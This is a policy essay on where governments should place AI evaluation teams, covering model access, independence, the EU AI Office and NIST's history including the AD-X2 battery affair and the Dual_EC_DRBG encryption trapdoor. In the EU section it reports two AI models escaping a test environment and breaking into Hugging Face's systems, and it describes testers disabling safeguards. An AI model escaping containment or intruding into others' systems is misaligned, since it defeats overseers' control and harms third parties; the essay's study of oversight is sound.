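# Where to house government AI evaluation: independence, competence and access to models

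## What government AI evaluation is and what its home affects

Government AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by a state, or by people working on its behalf, to find out what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds against misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Since 2023 at least eight national governments and the European Union have set up technical bodies for this work or given it to existing ones. Most of these bodies started as "AI safety institutes", and that term covers all of them here, although several now use another name.

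Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. Governments want independent knowledge because a minister deciding whether to restrict a model, or to warn banks and hospitals about it, would otherwise have only the developer's account. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The UK government had argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments need to develop technical expertise themselves to act responsibly in such a new and fast-moving field.

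The home, or host, of a government AI evaluation team is the organisation that employs the evaluators and controls their budget, staff and reporting line. The choice of host largely determines whom the evaluators can hire, which models they can access, and whether anyone outside government reads their findings.

### One evaluation, from handover to minister

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and "the UK institute" below) was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them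 widely. Most evaluations follow roughly the same steps, and the choice of host affects several of them.

The route begins with access. A chat window of the kind customers use is a poor instrument, because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion. It does not show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguard. The institute's testers therefore asked for a good deal more in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*:

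- a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- the means to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on examples of the testers' choosing
- regular technical talks with the company's own evaluators, before and during the tests

Whether a developer agrees to give access depends partly on which body asks and what powers it has. British law does not require companies to hand anything over, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. The American arrangement is also voluntary, and it is harder to judge because the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without disclosing the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes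 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

Next the evaluators decide what to test for and build the tests. This takes people who understand both AI models and the danger being tested for, and the host's pay scales and hiring rules limit whom it can recruit. The tests can also depend on what a state knows about how hostile groups try to make weapons, much of which is classified and open only to staff with a security clearance. A unit inside a ministry can usually get its people cleared and into the right meetings, but a university team or an international panel would need a special arrangement.

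One example of government AI evaluation is a benchmark published in October 2026. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, developed it with the evaluation unit in the US Commerce Department ("the US centre" below). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts assembled 600 questions, and the partners withheld the data so that no model could have been trained on the answers. Scale then tested about 30 leading models. They answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they answered it in most cases.

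Question sets like this are the cheapest method. The UK institute also has specialists probe models in realistic scenarios, and it runs "uplift" studies, which resemble clinical trials. In these studies, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much the AI improves their performance.

Once a report is written, someone decides who may read it. The AI Security Institute states that it never endorses a model as safe, and that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That is a fair reason for holding results back, but somebody must decide what counts as sensitive, and in a ministry that person answers to the minister through one or two intermediaries. The US centre stopped publishing its assessments altogether during 2026.

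The AI Security Institute has unusually direct access to the head of government for a technical body only three years old. On 29 November 2026 the institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The letter was a general warning rather than a report on one model. Its central judgement, quoted in the Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read that conclusion out to a parliamentary committee.

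### Competence, hazard and risk

The competence that matters when choosing a home for an evaluator combines skill, computing power and access to models. An evaluator needs all three. Excellent testers with only the public version of a model cannot tell what it could do if it did not refuse, and full access is of little use to a team with only enough computing power to run each task a few times. Weak testers, too few attempts and a restricted model all make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so an under-resourced body will tend to give false reassurance.

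An evaluator's competence may also affect its access to models. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that some AI companies said they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, but it suggests that a host that cannot attract good people may also lose access.

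Specialists in chemical and food safety separate hazard from risk, and the same distinction applies to what a competent evaluator can conclude about an AI model. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe the harm is in given conditions. A model that gives correct answers to dangerous chemistry questions is a hazard. The risk also depends on who can reach the model, whether its safeguards hold, and whether a user could buy the materials and carry out the laboratory steps. The 67% score in the chemistry benchmark is evidence about hazard. The finding that models answer questions they have themselves flagged is closer to evidence about risk. An uplift study is closer still, since it measures what people manage to do with the model's help, but even that doesn't give the probability of an attack.

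Risk assessment is the experts' task of establishing what the science shows about a danger. Risk management is the politicians' task of deciding whether to ban, restrict, warn, or accept the danger for the sake of the benefits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held that decisions about the risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, but found that the UK has no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. Where ministers have not set these limits, an evaluator who calls a result "concerning" is already doing a little risk management.

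### Four kinds of home and two kinds of independence

Governments that need scientific advice on dangerous things have housed it in four main ways.

- **A unit inside an agency or ministry.** The evaluators are civil servants in an existing department. The US centre and the UK institute both take this form.
- **A separate body set up by statute.** Such an arm's-length body has its own legal identity, board and budget line, outside a minister's daily direction. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the EU, is the example with the longest relevant record.
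- **Panels of outside experts.** A small secretariat convenes scientists who keep their ordinary jobs. The International Agency for Research on Cancer works this way when it classifies what can cause cancer.
- **Universities and contractor-run laboratories.** The state pays, and a university does the work on its own account or, along with non-profit bodies, operates a laboratory for the state under a long-term contract.

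People usually compare these homes by their independence, which can be formal or actual. Formal independence is protection written into law, such as a fixed term for the head or a duty to publish. Actual independence means that a body reaches and publishes findings even when its government or the industry dislikes them. A body with strong legal protection can still become timid, and one without it can publish unwelcome findings for as long as its minister tolerates this.

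The November letter illustrates how hard the second kind is to observe. The UK institute has almost no formal independence, yet it told the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", a finding that was probably unwelcome to AI companies. But Burnham was using the letter to argue for an international agreement on AI that he wanted from the G20 in 2027, so the warning supported his case. A stronger test would be whether a finding that embarrassed the government receiving it was still published.

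### The institutes and their hosts

Government AI safety institutes are recent and began in the UK. In April 2023 the UK announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped these three together as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluation was their central activity. The EU's AI Office, founded at about the same time, was an exception because it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

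Much of what that survey describes has since changed, including the names and hosts of the two leading institutes. The US centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It remains at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British budget. The centre had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

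In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had planned £60 million a year for the institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The prime minister then broke up the department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million without specifying the period it covers.

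The budgets for the EU, Singapore and Canada come from CFG. The American and British rows describe late 2026. The other rows describe each body in the year given, and some of those bodies will have changed since.

| Jurisdiction and body | Host | Legal form | Latest known budget | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Commerce Department | Unit of an agency; no statute of its own in June 2026 | $10m a year | Nov 2026 |
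| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (formerly DSIT) | Directorate of a ministry | £60m a year to 2029/30, plus £120m | Oct 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission, DG Connect | Part of the Commission, with regulatory powers | €46.5m for set-up | 2024 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a government agency | Unclear | 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University, under the state media and technology authority | University centre with a government designation | S$50m set-up grant (2022) | 2024 |
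| France: INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Grouping of existing state bodies, without legal identity | Unclear | 2025 |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Unit of a ministry | C$50m over five years | 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit of a state research institute | Unclear | 2024 |
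| India: AI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and IT | Network of universities and other partners around a government hub | Unclear | 2025 |

No government in the table has given its evaluators a separate legal identity, so evidence on how statutory bodies and expert panels behave has to come from older fields such as food and cancer. The British row also shows what lacking a legal identity means in practice, because the institute moved to a new ministry when a prime minister reorganised Whitehall.

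### What closeness buys and what it costs

Evaluators need to work closely with AI companies, which hold the models, and with governments, which hold the money, the secrets and the power to act on a report. This gives evaluators access and makes their work relevant, but it also exposes them to pressure, because both companies and governments have reasons to dislike their findings.

An institute's need for repeated access to companies' models can threaten its independence. Where access is voluntary, an institute about to publish an awkward report on one model will soon have to ask the same developer for access to the next. The testers can notice this even if the developer makes no threat. As early as 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported critics' concern that the first institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Legal powers of access would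 ease the problem, but institutes might lose the informal technical conversations that the British testers valued.

The same relationship with the government can look like influence to one observer and capture to another. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both groups could turn out to be right.

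Britain has gone further in joining the two roles, with less controversy. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Because she held both posts, there were very few steps between a test result and a decision. The adviser's job also covered economic growth, so she was involved both in measuring AI's risks and in helping the country profit from it.

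Distance from ministers and developers also has drawbacks. A body that owes them nothing can publish what it likes, but it may have only released models to test and no classified information to guide the tests, and its report may arrive after the decision. How far a government should accept these drawbacks depends on what it wants the evaluators to do, since a body that only measures can tolerate closer ties than one whose verdict keeps a product off the market.

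## Deciding the evaluator's job: measuring, judging or licensing

A government should settle what its evaluators are for before it decides where to house them, because their job determines the powers, staff and distance from ministers they need. In practice, money and convenience often come first. The political philosopher Rob Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalled that Congress never authorised or funded the US institute where he worked in 2024, and that the Commerce Department paid for it with "couch change" from its own budget. A team housed this way is likely to take on its host's habits, treating evaluation as standards work in a standards agency or as a compliance check in a regulator.

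### Four jobs

The people who ran the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the US centre could do any of four jobs, each carrying more political weight than the one before. They could study whether a high score predicts anything about real weapons, only report the scores, say that the danger is too great, or forbid the developer to release the model.

| Job | Powers | Skills | Distance from ministers |
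|---|---|---|---|
| Developing measurement methods | None, though access to models helps | Test design, statistics, knowledge of the danger | Little |
| Reporting what a model can do | Access before release; a right to publish | The same, plus practice in getting round safeguards | Enough that no minister can edit or delay a report |
| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | The same, plus information on users, safeguards and incidents | Risk analysis, knowledge of likely attackers, economics | Ministers set the limit in advance and stay out of single cases |
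| Permitting or blocking release | Legal power to demand evidence, give orders and impose fines | Lawyers and investigators as well as testers | Either full independence in single cases, or a minister who decides openly and answers to parliament |

The other three jobs depend on measurement, though it looks like the most modest of them. Reich complained that companies each "make up a bunch of stuff" and call it red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The US institute wanted tests that another laboratory could repeat. Reich also pointed out that a legislature can require watermarks on AI-generated content, but nobody can enforce the law until people with technical knowledge have written a standard for them.

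Even if an evaluator only reports its findings, others may treat its reports as approvals. According to Reich, companies had an interest in the US institute's tests because they could then say they were not grading their own homework, and because the tests might help them if they were later held liable for a disaster. His colleagues repeatedly insisted that they were "not a safety certification agency", since they ran only narrow tests on a few national security dangers. An access agreement could address this by forbidding the developer to present a test as an endorsement.

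Judging requires a limit of the kind British ministers have not yet set. Licensing also raises questions that testers rarely face, such as how long they may take, what evidence they must show the developer and who hears an appeal. The rule for missed deadlines matters most, because an understaffed licensing body will approve models by default if developers may release them once the deadline passes, and block them by default if developers must wait for a decision.

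### Whether to separate assessors from decision-makers

The argument for separating assessment from the decision is that an official responsible for both may have a reason to soften the finding. If blocking a model would cost the government a large investment, the official can make the model look safer without falsifying a result, by allowing ten attempts at each task instead of a hundred or describing a 30% success rate as "limited". Both choices will look defensible. An assessor with no part in the decision has less reason to make them. If the assessor also publishes the finding, a minister can still overrule it, but has to do so in public.

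Separation may also keep developers talking. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the EU's AI Office "very cooperative" until August 2026, when it gained the power to punish. In its first formal requests, the office then assumed that companies had their documents ready. Engineers have good reason to consult lawyers before discussing a weakness with an office that they know can fine their employer.

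The US National Research Council's 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which dealt mainly with chemicals that might cause cancer, advised agencies to keep risk assessment clearly distinct from risk management, but not to move it into a separate organisation. One reason was that assessors and regulators need to talk to each other to interpret the estimates.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, took the objection further in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientific committees that advise the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. She distinguished research science from "regulatory science", which produces knowledge for an official decision. Researchers can choose their questions and wait for better data, while regulatory scientists work to deadlines on questions chosen by others, often from unpublished company studies.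 They answer to courts and legislators as well as to other scientists. Waiting is also a decision for them, because a product stays on or off the market in the meantime.

Jasanoff concluded that no natural line divides the science in such work from the policy. Advisers and officials negotiate where it falls, and both have something to gain. The line matters because an agency can protect a political choice by calling it scientific, while its critics can attack a finding by calling it political. She thought advice held up better when the two sides could negotiate the line than under rules meant to keep them strictly apart. The best they could hope for was "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge that passes scientific scrutiny and is good enough for a reasoned decision, even though certainty isn't possible in the time available.

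AI evaluation fits her description closely. Someone has to decide whether the test subjects should be novices or trained chemists, and how many attempts a model gets. Experiments can't settle those choices, because they depend on which attackers the government wants to guard against. Assessors who never speak to the decision-maker will make the choices alone, and may test something the decision-maker didn't need to know. Whether a risk is acceptable is even less of a scientific question, since two people who agree on every probability can disagree about what benefits would justify the risk.

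But her cases come from American agencies whose advisory committees mostly meet in public and whose decisions often end up in court. That scrutiny limits how far negotiation can turn into pressure, and it is absent when a minister's office talks privately to a team in the same ministry. The sensible compromise is probably to give decision-makers a say in the questions before testing begins, but no say in the findings. This requires different people to sign the finding and the decision, which is possible within one organisation but easier to enforce across two. The European Food Safety Authority follows the stricter model, in which one institution assesses the risk and another decides what to do about it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer only identifies hazards, without assessing how large the risk is.

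### Evaluator and regulator under one roof: the EU AI Office

The EU took the opposite approach. Its AI Office, part of the digital department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The office also promotes the AI industry, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One of its six units deals with safety and another with regulation and compliance. The other four work on research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

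The safety unit is the EU's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute, but it also implements and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to *European Union, AI Office*, a page by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The unit's head can therefore handle both a test result and the proposal to act on it, but that post was vacant for a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the unit got its first head in December 2025 and that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed one.

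Staffing at the EU AI Office has improved but remains thin. Euronews (2024) reported an initial plan for about 100 staff, with no additional money in the EU's budget to 2027. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. A month later, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a lower figure for the unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units together, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

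The Office buys in much of its testing. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The sum is small compared with the UK institute's yearly budget. Five of the six contracts cover one kind of danger each, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it will produce threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. Contractors therefore do part of the measuring and reporting, while officials keep the judging and blocking. This gives the Office some separation between these jobs, although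 officials choose and pay the contractors.

The scientific panel is further removed. Its 60 experts, most of them academics, began renewable two-year terms in June 2026 and serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to evaluate models and can alert the Office to a systemic risk, so outsiders can raise a danger that officials have missed or would prefer not to address. The European Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest, which matter because the field is so small. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the panel and so advises an office that also pays his organisation for evaluations.

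Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies do not need its permission to release a model, so the Office can block a model but is not a full licensing body. That could change with an EU consortium on AI safety and cyber risk, which the French consultancy Capgemini is to lead. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported that the programme could lead to mandatory audits before the most capable models go into use.

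The first hard case came in July, before the powers took effect, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

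The Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed its own questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every breach, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. This is the best evidence so far for housing evaluators and the regulator in the same institution, because the regulator used its authority to put scientists' questions to the companies within about six weeks.

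The Office's powers were poorly suited to the incident. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the OpenAI models escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes at all. Legislators had given the Office the job of regulating products on the market, but the danger appeared earlier, at a stage that an evaluator with pre-deployment access would have been examining.

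By late November the Office's public enforcement record still consisted mainly of questions to companies. An open letter from three campaign groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or market removal. The letter also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. It is therefore too early to tell whether the Office's officials would soften an awkward finding, though there is pressure to do so. According to a New York Times investigation covered in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and commissioners were still weighing the economic and geopolitical costs of stricter regulation. Politicians are entitled to weigh those costs, but evaluators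 should not let them influence test reports.

### Signs of a badly drawn job

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic warning against having a single unit both promote an industry and judge it. It did both for nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a new body. The AI Office avoids the worst version of this problem by keeping promotion and safety in different units, but both answer to the same leadership. One practical check is whether the person who appraises the head of testing also has targets for investment or AI uptake.

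Findings phrased as policy are fairly easy to spot. "With safeguards off, the model helped novices complete four of the six steps" would be a finding. "The model should not be released" and "the model is safe enough" are decisions. Readers should be able to accept every sentence of an assessment whether or not they want the model released. If they can't, the fault may lie with a minister who asked for a verdict without setting a limit on acceptable risk.

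Agencies can also end up running the same tests. Araujo and colleagues recorded an early worry that AI safety institutes would duplicate existing bodies, especially those that write standards. EU bodies could now overlap in several areas. Anthropic has offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, while the AI Office has its own cyber specialists and contractors. ChatGPT falls under both the EU's law on online platforms and the AI Act, and a policy researcher whose work Uuk summarises has recommended that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

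Repeating a test is useful if the two teams compare methods and results, but wasteful if they request access from the developer separately and don't share their findings. Sharing a supplier saves money, but a flaw in the supplier's methods could give two governments the same wrong answer. This could happen with SecureBio (2026), which is developing biological threat evaluations for the AI Office after winning an earlier contract from the US centre.

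## A unit inside a government agency: the record of NIST

The Commerce Department put its AI evaluators in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023. Congress founded NIST in 1901, and it was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It has more than a century of experience testing things inside a government department. Its scientists maintain the country's reference standards for quantities such as the volt, develop test methods, and write technical standards that others may adopt. It has almost no power to regulate. When a senator asked in 1953 whether the bureau was regulating in all but name, its director replied "we are a fact finding organization", according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history.

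Companies cooperate with NIST partly because, unlike the EU's AI Office, it can't fine them. They also benefit from measurements their customers trust. Makers of building materials once jointly asked the bureau to measure the acoustic properties of their products, and agreed to let it publish the brand names, because architects needed the figures. NIST notes that American industry and users abroad have widely adopted the security standards it writes for federal agencies. All of this depends on trust, and FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) counted credibility and neutrality among the agency's main assets.

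The old bureau had rules to protect its neutrality. It normally tested commercial products only when another agency asked, left brand names out of its publications unless the makers agreed, and barred companies from using its name in advertisements. Testing for regulators cost it $25,000 in 1952, about 0.05% of its budget.

The bureau got into trouble when it broke those rules. In 1942, under wartime pressure, it tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella for a private promoter. After one summer it rated two of four walls "excellent", although such tests normally ran for years. By the following May it rated none "excellent" and one "poor". But the promoter had the first report, and New York City's building board published it in full when approving the paint. After *Reader's Digest* praised Aquella, more than 20,000 people wrote to the bureau, which replied with a letter from its director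 correcting the magazine's account. Would-be distributors complained through the governor of Georgia, and the commerce secretary withdrew the letter.

### Battery AD-X2, 1948 to 1953

The bureau had tested additives for car batteries since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it issued a circular condemning them all, without naming any product. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator from Oakland, California, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said could revive dead batteries. His consultant, a respected retired chemistry professor, wrote to the bureau in 1948 to argue that the powder was different. The bureau followed its rules and declined to test it. AD-X2 turned out to be a mixture of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, the same salts as in many of the additives the bureau had already rejected.

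That refusal gave Ritchie a fair complaint, since the bureau had in effect condemned his product years before it existed. The head of the bureau's battery section tested AD-X2 in January 1949 and found no benefit, but told nobody outside the bureau. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, asked for a test in 1950. That August the bureau broke its rule against naming brands by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that campaigned against false advertising, announce that AD-X2 did not work. Ritchie's sales rose at first, as magazines sided with the small businessman, then fell after the bureau published a full technical circular in January 1951. He had his distributors write letters, and in the second half of 1951, 28 senators and one congressman contacted the bureau.

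Allen Astin, a physicist who took over as acting director that autumn, tried to settle the matter with a procedure Ritchie had proposed. In 1952 the bureau's staff treated half of a set of batteries with AD-X2, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from ten batteries and could not tell the treated ones from the rest. Ritchie rejected the result because the staff had changed a rule about when to replace acid with water. Astin thought they had both agreed to the change, but nobody had put it in writing. An evaluator can avoid this kind of dispute by having the developer sign the final protocol before the first run. Ritchie's supporters could soon also cite tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that appeared to favour AD-X2.

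The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953 promising to help small businesses. The historian Martin (2025), in *Political currents*, notes that the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired the board of a company that used and liked AD-X2. The events of the next few weeks went quickly:

- **24 February:** the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". Weeks and the chairman of the Senate's small business committee got the order suspended three days later.
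- **4 March:** Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who oversaw the bureau, ordered it to stop giving out information on battery additives. The department's head of publications told the bureau to burn its circular. They settled for locking the copies away, and a bureau photographer copied the underlying data to make sure it survived.
- **24 March:** Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation, and Astin gave it.
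- **31 March:** the news reached the papers. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau's staff were not objective enough, because "they discount entirely the play of the market place".

Scientists took this to mean that their results had to please politicians. Societies that usually avoided politics protested, among them the American Physical Society (APS), then led by Enrico Fermi. According to APS, its council declared on 1 May that a scientist must investigate "without shading his conclusions under political or other pressures". Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, more than a tenth of the workforce according to Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025). Schooley judges in *Allen V. Astin* that their departure would have doomed several programmes of national and military importance. The threat carried weight because of the Korean War. The military supplied 80% of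 the bureau's budget in the 1952 financial year, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. The head of the bureau's weapons research warned that industry was offering his engineers very high salaries, and that his divisions could become useless in less than a year.

Weeks also needed help from people he did not control. The bureau's founding law provided for a Visiting Committee of outside scientists, who inspected the bureau every year and reported to the secretary. Weeks had promised the Senate an inquiry into the bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests. Detlev Bronk, the Academy's president and a member of the Visiting Committee, refused to organise the review unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. Distillations credits an order from President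 Eisenhower, while the official history credits Bronk and the committee, and both may have played a part.

At Senate hearings in June, the small business committee kept asking how so many satisfied customers could be wrong. Astin replied that customers who treat every battery have nothing to compare the results with. The bureau's staff suspected that customers saw results because they followed the instructions on the packet, which told them to clean the battery posts and charge slowly. Few of the senators seemed persuaded. Weeks had asked the Visiting Committee for a list of candidates for director, but it unanimously urged him to keep Astin, and he announced on 21 August that he would. The Academy's panel did not report until 30 October, after Weeks had made his decision. It called the bureau's battery testing excellent and found AD-X2 "without merit".

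On 20 August, the day before Weeks's announcement, the postmaster general cancelled the suspended fraud order, citing conflicting scientific testimony and too little proof that Ritchie meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case and held 103 sessions. Its examiner decided that users' testimony offset the scientific evidence, and the full commission dropped the complaint in 1956.

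### What protected the bureau, and what did not

Martin concludes that the scientists' victory was political and institutional and did not rest on the strength of their facts. The bureau's reputation brought the scientific societies to its side within days, and the staff's threat made the dismissal more damaging. The Visiting Committee helped because Weeks could not conduct a credible inquiry without its members. But Martin found that some members doubted Astin as director and at first considered using the affair to install someone they preferred. They defended him once they saw that the independence of government science was at stake.

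A modern evaluator might not have the same help. A threat to resign works only if the government needs the people making it, and in 1953 it needed weapons engineers much more than battery testers. AI evaluators can also find well-paid jobs in industry, but a minister who wants fewer findings might welcome their resignations.

The law did very little to protect the bureau's independence. The president could dismiss the director at will, and only custom had stopped earlier administrations from appointing their own when they took office. No law stopped the department from suppressing the circular either. The official history reports no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on distributing it. Astin got his job back, but the circular apparently stayed banned, so the bureau regained only part of its actual independence. The public got an authoritative verdict on AD-X2 from the Academy instead.

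The bureau also gave up some of its work. A second panel, which reviewed all the bureau's functions, recommended that the commerce secretary share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, and the bureau eventually stopped that testing. On the same panel's advice, four weapons divisions with 2,000 staff moved to the armed forces in September 1953. The bureau could then rebuild its basic research on measurement, but it had lost the employees whose threat to leave had worried the government most.

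Weeks had a reasonable point about the bureau's power. An unfavourable report could prompt two regulators to act, and a small company without expert help would struggle to contest it. That is a good argument for letting a developer see and answer a finding before publication, but it doesn't justify removing the director or hiding the report.

In May 1953 Representative DeWitt Hyde, a Maryland Republican, introduced a bill to take the bureau out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent agency called the National Physical Sciences Laboratories. Physics Today's *Independent NBS Proposed* described a governing board of 18 members appointed by the president, plus the director. In Physics Today's *Integrity of Science in Government*, the physicist Gaylord Harnwell supported the idea if the bureau's place in the department was in fact exposing it to harmful commercial pressure. The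 bill, which did not become law, would have removed the commerce secretary from the chain of command, but the president would still have chosen the director. Half of the 18 board members would have come from the armed services, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, so the bureau might have faced military pressure instead of commercial pressure.

### An encryption standard shaped by the NSA

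NIST's next well-documented failure of independence drew little public protest for years and involved no dismissal. It concerned a standard, published in 2006, with four methods of generating the unpredictable numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can read the encrypted messages. One of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and intercepts those of others. The NSA therefore had expertise that NIST lacked and a motive to leave a weakness that only it knew about.

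The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers, but working backwards to find the multiplier is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number, s. At each step it publishes most of the digits of one coordinate of the point sQ, and it uses the point sP to make its next secret number. An outsider who sees the output normally can't work out sP. But whoever chose the two points may know a number d such that P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

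d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number, and therefore all the generator's later output. In its most common version, the standard dropped only 16 bits from each output, so an attacker would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. The NSA supplied the recommended P and Q.

NIST had warnings from 2005, when it learned of the possible trapdoor through its work with an industry group that was drafting a parallel standard. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was also slightly biased, which should have disqualified the method on its own. Dropping more bits would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained the trapdoor. NIST gave users a way to generate their own points, but it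 recommended the NSA's and required them for NIST validation.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it withdrew its support. More than 50 validated products included the method by then, and some versions of a widely sold encryption library used it by default.

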